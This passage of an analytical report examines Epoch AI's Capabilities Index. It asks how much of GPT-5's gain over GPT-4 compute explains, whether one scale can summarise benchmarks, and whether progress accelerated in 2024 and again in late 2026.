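|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 13% | about 6,300-fold |
| 0.168 | 0.19 | 18% | about 520-fold |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 22% | about 190-fold |

The compute estimates are uncertain too. If GPT-4's compute were at the bottom of its range and GPT-5's at the top, the increase would be 24-fold. Even the unlikely combination of this increase and a k of 0.20 would explain only 61% of the gain.

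With k at 0.168, the roughly 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 predicts a gain of 0.71, or about 17 points on the public index. GPT-4's measured lead over InstructGPT is 21 points. The comparison is rough because InstructGPT's position is poorly known, but it suggests that compute could account for most of GPT-4's gain and only a small part of GPT-5's.

GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the original scale and about 12 points above it on the public index, although GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller. If so, extra training compute explains none of that gain. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and GPT-5 scored 91%.

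Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, explains part of what remains after subtracting compute. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed to match a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The range is wide, from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. With the low k from Llama 3.1, compute explains less of the past gains, and the estimate of algorithmic progress rises to 20-fold a year. Ho and colleagues found that value suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their method also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

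Some of the gain also comes from computation that a model does after training, while answering a question. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME and 138.1 on the index without extended thinking, and 78% and 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking. The index uses each model's best score across such settings, so reasoning models' scores include the gain from extended thinking, while GPT-4 had no comparable mode. The sixfold figure therefore combines the effects of more efficient training and heavier use of computation afterwards.

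### Whether one number is enough

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation on average. On those with more than 25, it explained 71%. Ruan similarly found, using a different set of models, that one average captured nearly 80% of the variation.

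The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch's Greg Burnham found that two independent patterns explained most of the variation in the scores. The first was general capability, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

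Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. This matters for GPT-5 because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If reasoning models improved most in those areas, the general index overstates how much they improved elsewhere.

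Another version of the index includes human scores and has four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Models have passed every human group on the science axis, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The extra detail makes the results less stable, since four of the ten runs used to fit the model placed the human groups somewhat differently.

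A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

A deeper objection is that the spacing of the scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But if capability really doubled with every 10 points, the second rise would be 16 times as large as the first. One could redraw every benchmark's curve to match without changing any predicted score. IQ has a similar problem, because the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

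Stretching the index's scale would change the gaps between models but not their ranking. METR's time horizons give some outside support for the size of those gaps. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-5's 24-point lead over GPT-4 implies a 28-fold increase, close to the 25-fold increase that METR measured. This support has become less independent because Epoch now includes METR's time horizons in the index.

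This objection applies more strongly to the compute calculation than to the ranking. The calculation takes its value of k from Meta's models, nearly all of which are weaker than GPT-4, and applies it to the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If a unit of capability is easier or harder to gain at that level than at lower levels, compute's true share of the gain will differ from 18%.

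## Whether the trend over time has broken

Plotting the highest score on the index against release dates shows how quickly the best models improve. Epoch published three analyses of such plots between December 2025 and September 2026. All three found that progress sped up in 2024, but they differ on when that year, by how much and in what way.

### Three ways a trend can speed up

A one-off jump in level raises scores, after which the yearly gain returns to its earlier size. A change of slope raises the yearly gain, which then stays at the new size. In continuous acceleration, the gain grows every year. The table illustrates each pattern with invented yearly gains, in index points.

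| Year | Jump in level | Change of slope | Continuous acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 16 |

The jump and the change of slope look identical through the fourth year and first differ in the fifth. A change of slope is even harder to tell from continuous acceleration. In this example, both add 66 points over six years and are at most 2 points apart at the end of each year, a smaller gap than the width of Epoch's 90% ranges for single models. If both patterns continued for another four years, they would be 28 points apart, which is more than GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.

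The spacing of the scale depends on an assumption, so the spacing itself could produce a gentle bend, but it could hardly create or hide a sudden jump at one date. Epoch AI advises against interpreting the absolute slope and treats only changes in slope as meaningful.

### The break of April 2024

For the December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI took 149 models released over the previous four years and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet, trying 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a 1.85-fold speed-up.

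Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend wherever the data bend. Epoch therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard measures for which lower is better. Both measure how badly a curve misses the data and add a penalty for each number the fit has to estimate. AIC adds 2 per number, and BIC adds about 2.8 with 17 data points. The joined lines need two extra numbers, a second slope and a date for the break.

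| Fit | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The joined lines score better on both measures despite the penalties. Epoch calculates that the BIC difference favours a break by a factor of 5.7, which gives the break a probability of 85% if both descriptions were considered equally likely beforehand.

Epoch also repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The 90% intervals for the rate of progress were 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1.

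The trend line before the break is less well supported than the one after it, because only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022, when benchmark results were sparse. The range for the earliest record, DeepMind's Gopher, is 82 to 110. Epoch says its conclusions don't change substantially when models from before 2023 are excluded.

Searching for the best date also makes it more likely that random variation will be mistaken for a break. Ho and colleagues measured this problem in their earlier paper by running a detection test on simulated data, and the test raised a false alarm in 38% of the series that contained no acceleration. In the real data they estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up, slightly higher than the estimate Epoch published in December. Their test did not count it as an acceleration because it was just under their threshold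 of 2.

With so many false alarms, crossing the threshold would have been weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, crossing the threshold would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Epoch's resampling doesn't solve this problem, because if 17 points bend by chance, most random samples of those points will bend too.

METR's time horizons provide some separate evidence. Epoch found that their growth became 40% faster in October 2024. The time horizon doubled about every nine months from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1-preview, then about every four months from o1-preview to GPT-5. This change doesn't show up when comparing only GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the time horizon doubled every six months or so both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

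### Testing the curves on later data

A curve that captures a real trend should predict the performance of models released after those it was fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process.

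The slowest-growing candidate was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another candidate used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. These lines didn't have to meet, so they could show a jump in level as well as a change in slope.

The study applied the curves to four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
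- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a later version of the machine-learning test

On the first three, the separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad result held under four ways of preparing the data. One filled in the days between records with a steadily rising line, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

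Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence that the pace was not constant, but much weaker evidence that it increased once rather than continuously.

Dividing the models by type avoids the search for a best date, but it still involves some hindsight, since Epoch had already noticed in December that the speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation for each answer. The fits can't show how much each change contributed.

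Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

Epoch also warns that the three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. But WeirdML is also an automatically scored programming test, so if progress didn't speed up there, easy checking can't fully explain why it did on the other three.

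### The head start of reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two lines for the index. The reasoning line runs through 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line runs through ten, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. The jump is the 4.7-point gap between them, which equals almost nine months of progress at the old rate. By the end of February 2025, the reasoning line's steeper slope had widened the gap to 8.3 points.

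The size of the jump is uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals for a new record-setting model on the day of o1-mini's release were 133.3 to 140.6 for reasoning models and 127.3 to 137.7 for other models, so they overlap considerably.

The earlier rate is 8 points a year in the December analysis but 6 in the September one, mainly because the two trend lines cover different models. The December line starts with Gopher, at 104, and includes the rise to GPT-4, at 126. The September line leaves out that rise and starts with the year when GPT-4 had the top score, which ended when Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Starting with a year of so little progress lowers the average rate.

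The September line also includes non-reasoning models released after April 2024. The non-reasoning record rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, nearly twice the line's average rate. That comparison starts from a low point, but it suggests some of the speed-up began before reasoning models appeared.

It would also help explain why the December analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. Another possible reason is that lines that have to meet cannot show a jump, so the steeper one has to start earlier to reach the higher level in time. When extended, the two September lines cross in early February 2024, much closer to the April break than to the release of o1-mini.

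Among reasoning models, the record rose at a steady pace until mid-2026. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If progress had been accelerating continuously, the second rate should have been clearly higher. These rates depend on three models' scores, so they don't rule out a slow acceleration, but they fit a single change of slope better.

### The trend as a forecast

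Epoch fitted the reasoning line to records up to June 2026, so the scores of later models can be used to test it. The line gives a score of 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for a model that sets a record on that date.

By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, while Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Lee. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also scored 166, about a point below the line. Gemini tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and ranked behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

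Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, 6 points above the trend line and at the upper edge of the 90% interval for that day. That put it about five months ahead of the trend. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 as one of the top two models on the index.

Part of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend may come from changes in the index. Epoch had just switched to the Bayesian method that Álvarez and Barry describe, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Scores also shift when Epoch refits the index with new results. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by November. If Fable 5.2's score was also raised by 3 points, it would be 171 on the earlier scale, well inside the interval. The treatment of perfect scores that Tim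 H criticises adds some uncertainty, especially for the strongest models.

The December 2025 analysis allows a longer test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record then, at 154.0. Adding 15.5 points a year gives a projected record of 169 for 9 November 2026, which matches GPT-6 Astra's score and is 5 points below Fable 5.2's.

At the older rate of 6 points a year, the non-reasoning line would have reached only 147 by December 2026. Adding the one-off jump of 4.7 points brings it to about 152, still more than 20 points below the actual record. No plausible correction for the change of method closes that gap, so a jump in level alone can't explain progress since 2024, and the slope must have risen too.

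### Signs of a second acceleration

The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, a rate of 27 points a year. Subtracting 3 points from that rise to account for changes in the index lowers the rate to 20 points a year, still well above the trend of 14. One possible cause is that AI systems now contribute to AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

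In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used private data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the 2024 break, so this would be a second acceleration. METR thought AI's help with research was probably the main cause. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

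The assessment used Anthropic's own version of the index, adapted from Epoch AI's code. This version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic began including these scores in its model documentation with Claude Mythos Preview, but only as a chart, so the values used in the post had to be extracted from it.

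A score of 160 on Anthropic's version is not necessarily equivalent to 160 on Epoch's. The two sets of benchmarks can be put on a common scale only through models tested on benchmarks from both, and there are few such models. Small errors in their results can therefore shift or stretch the scores that depend on internal tests.

A uniform stretch of the scale would not affect METR's main finding, because it would change the earlier and later rates of improvement by the same proportion. An uneven stretch could affect it, because recent models will seem to improve faster than they do if the hardest internal benchmarks are spaced too far apart.

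Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Larger measurement errors would make it harder to tell from tests of public models whether Fable 5.2 marks a new trend or is just an unusually strong model.
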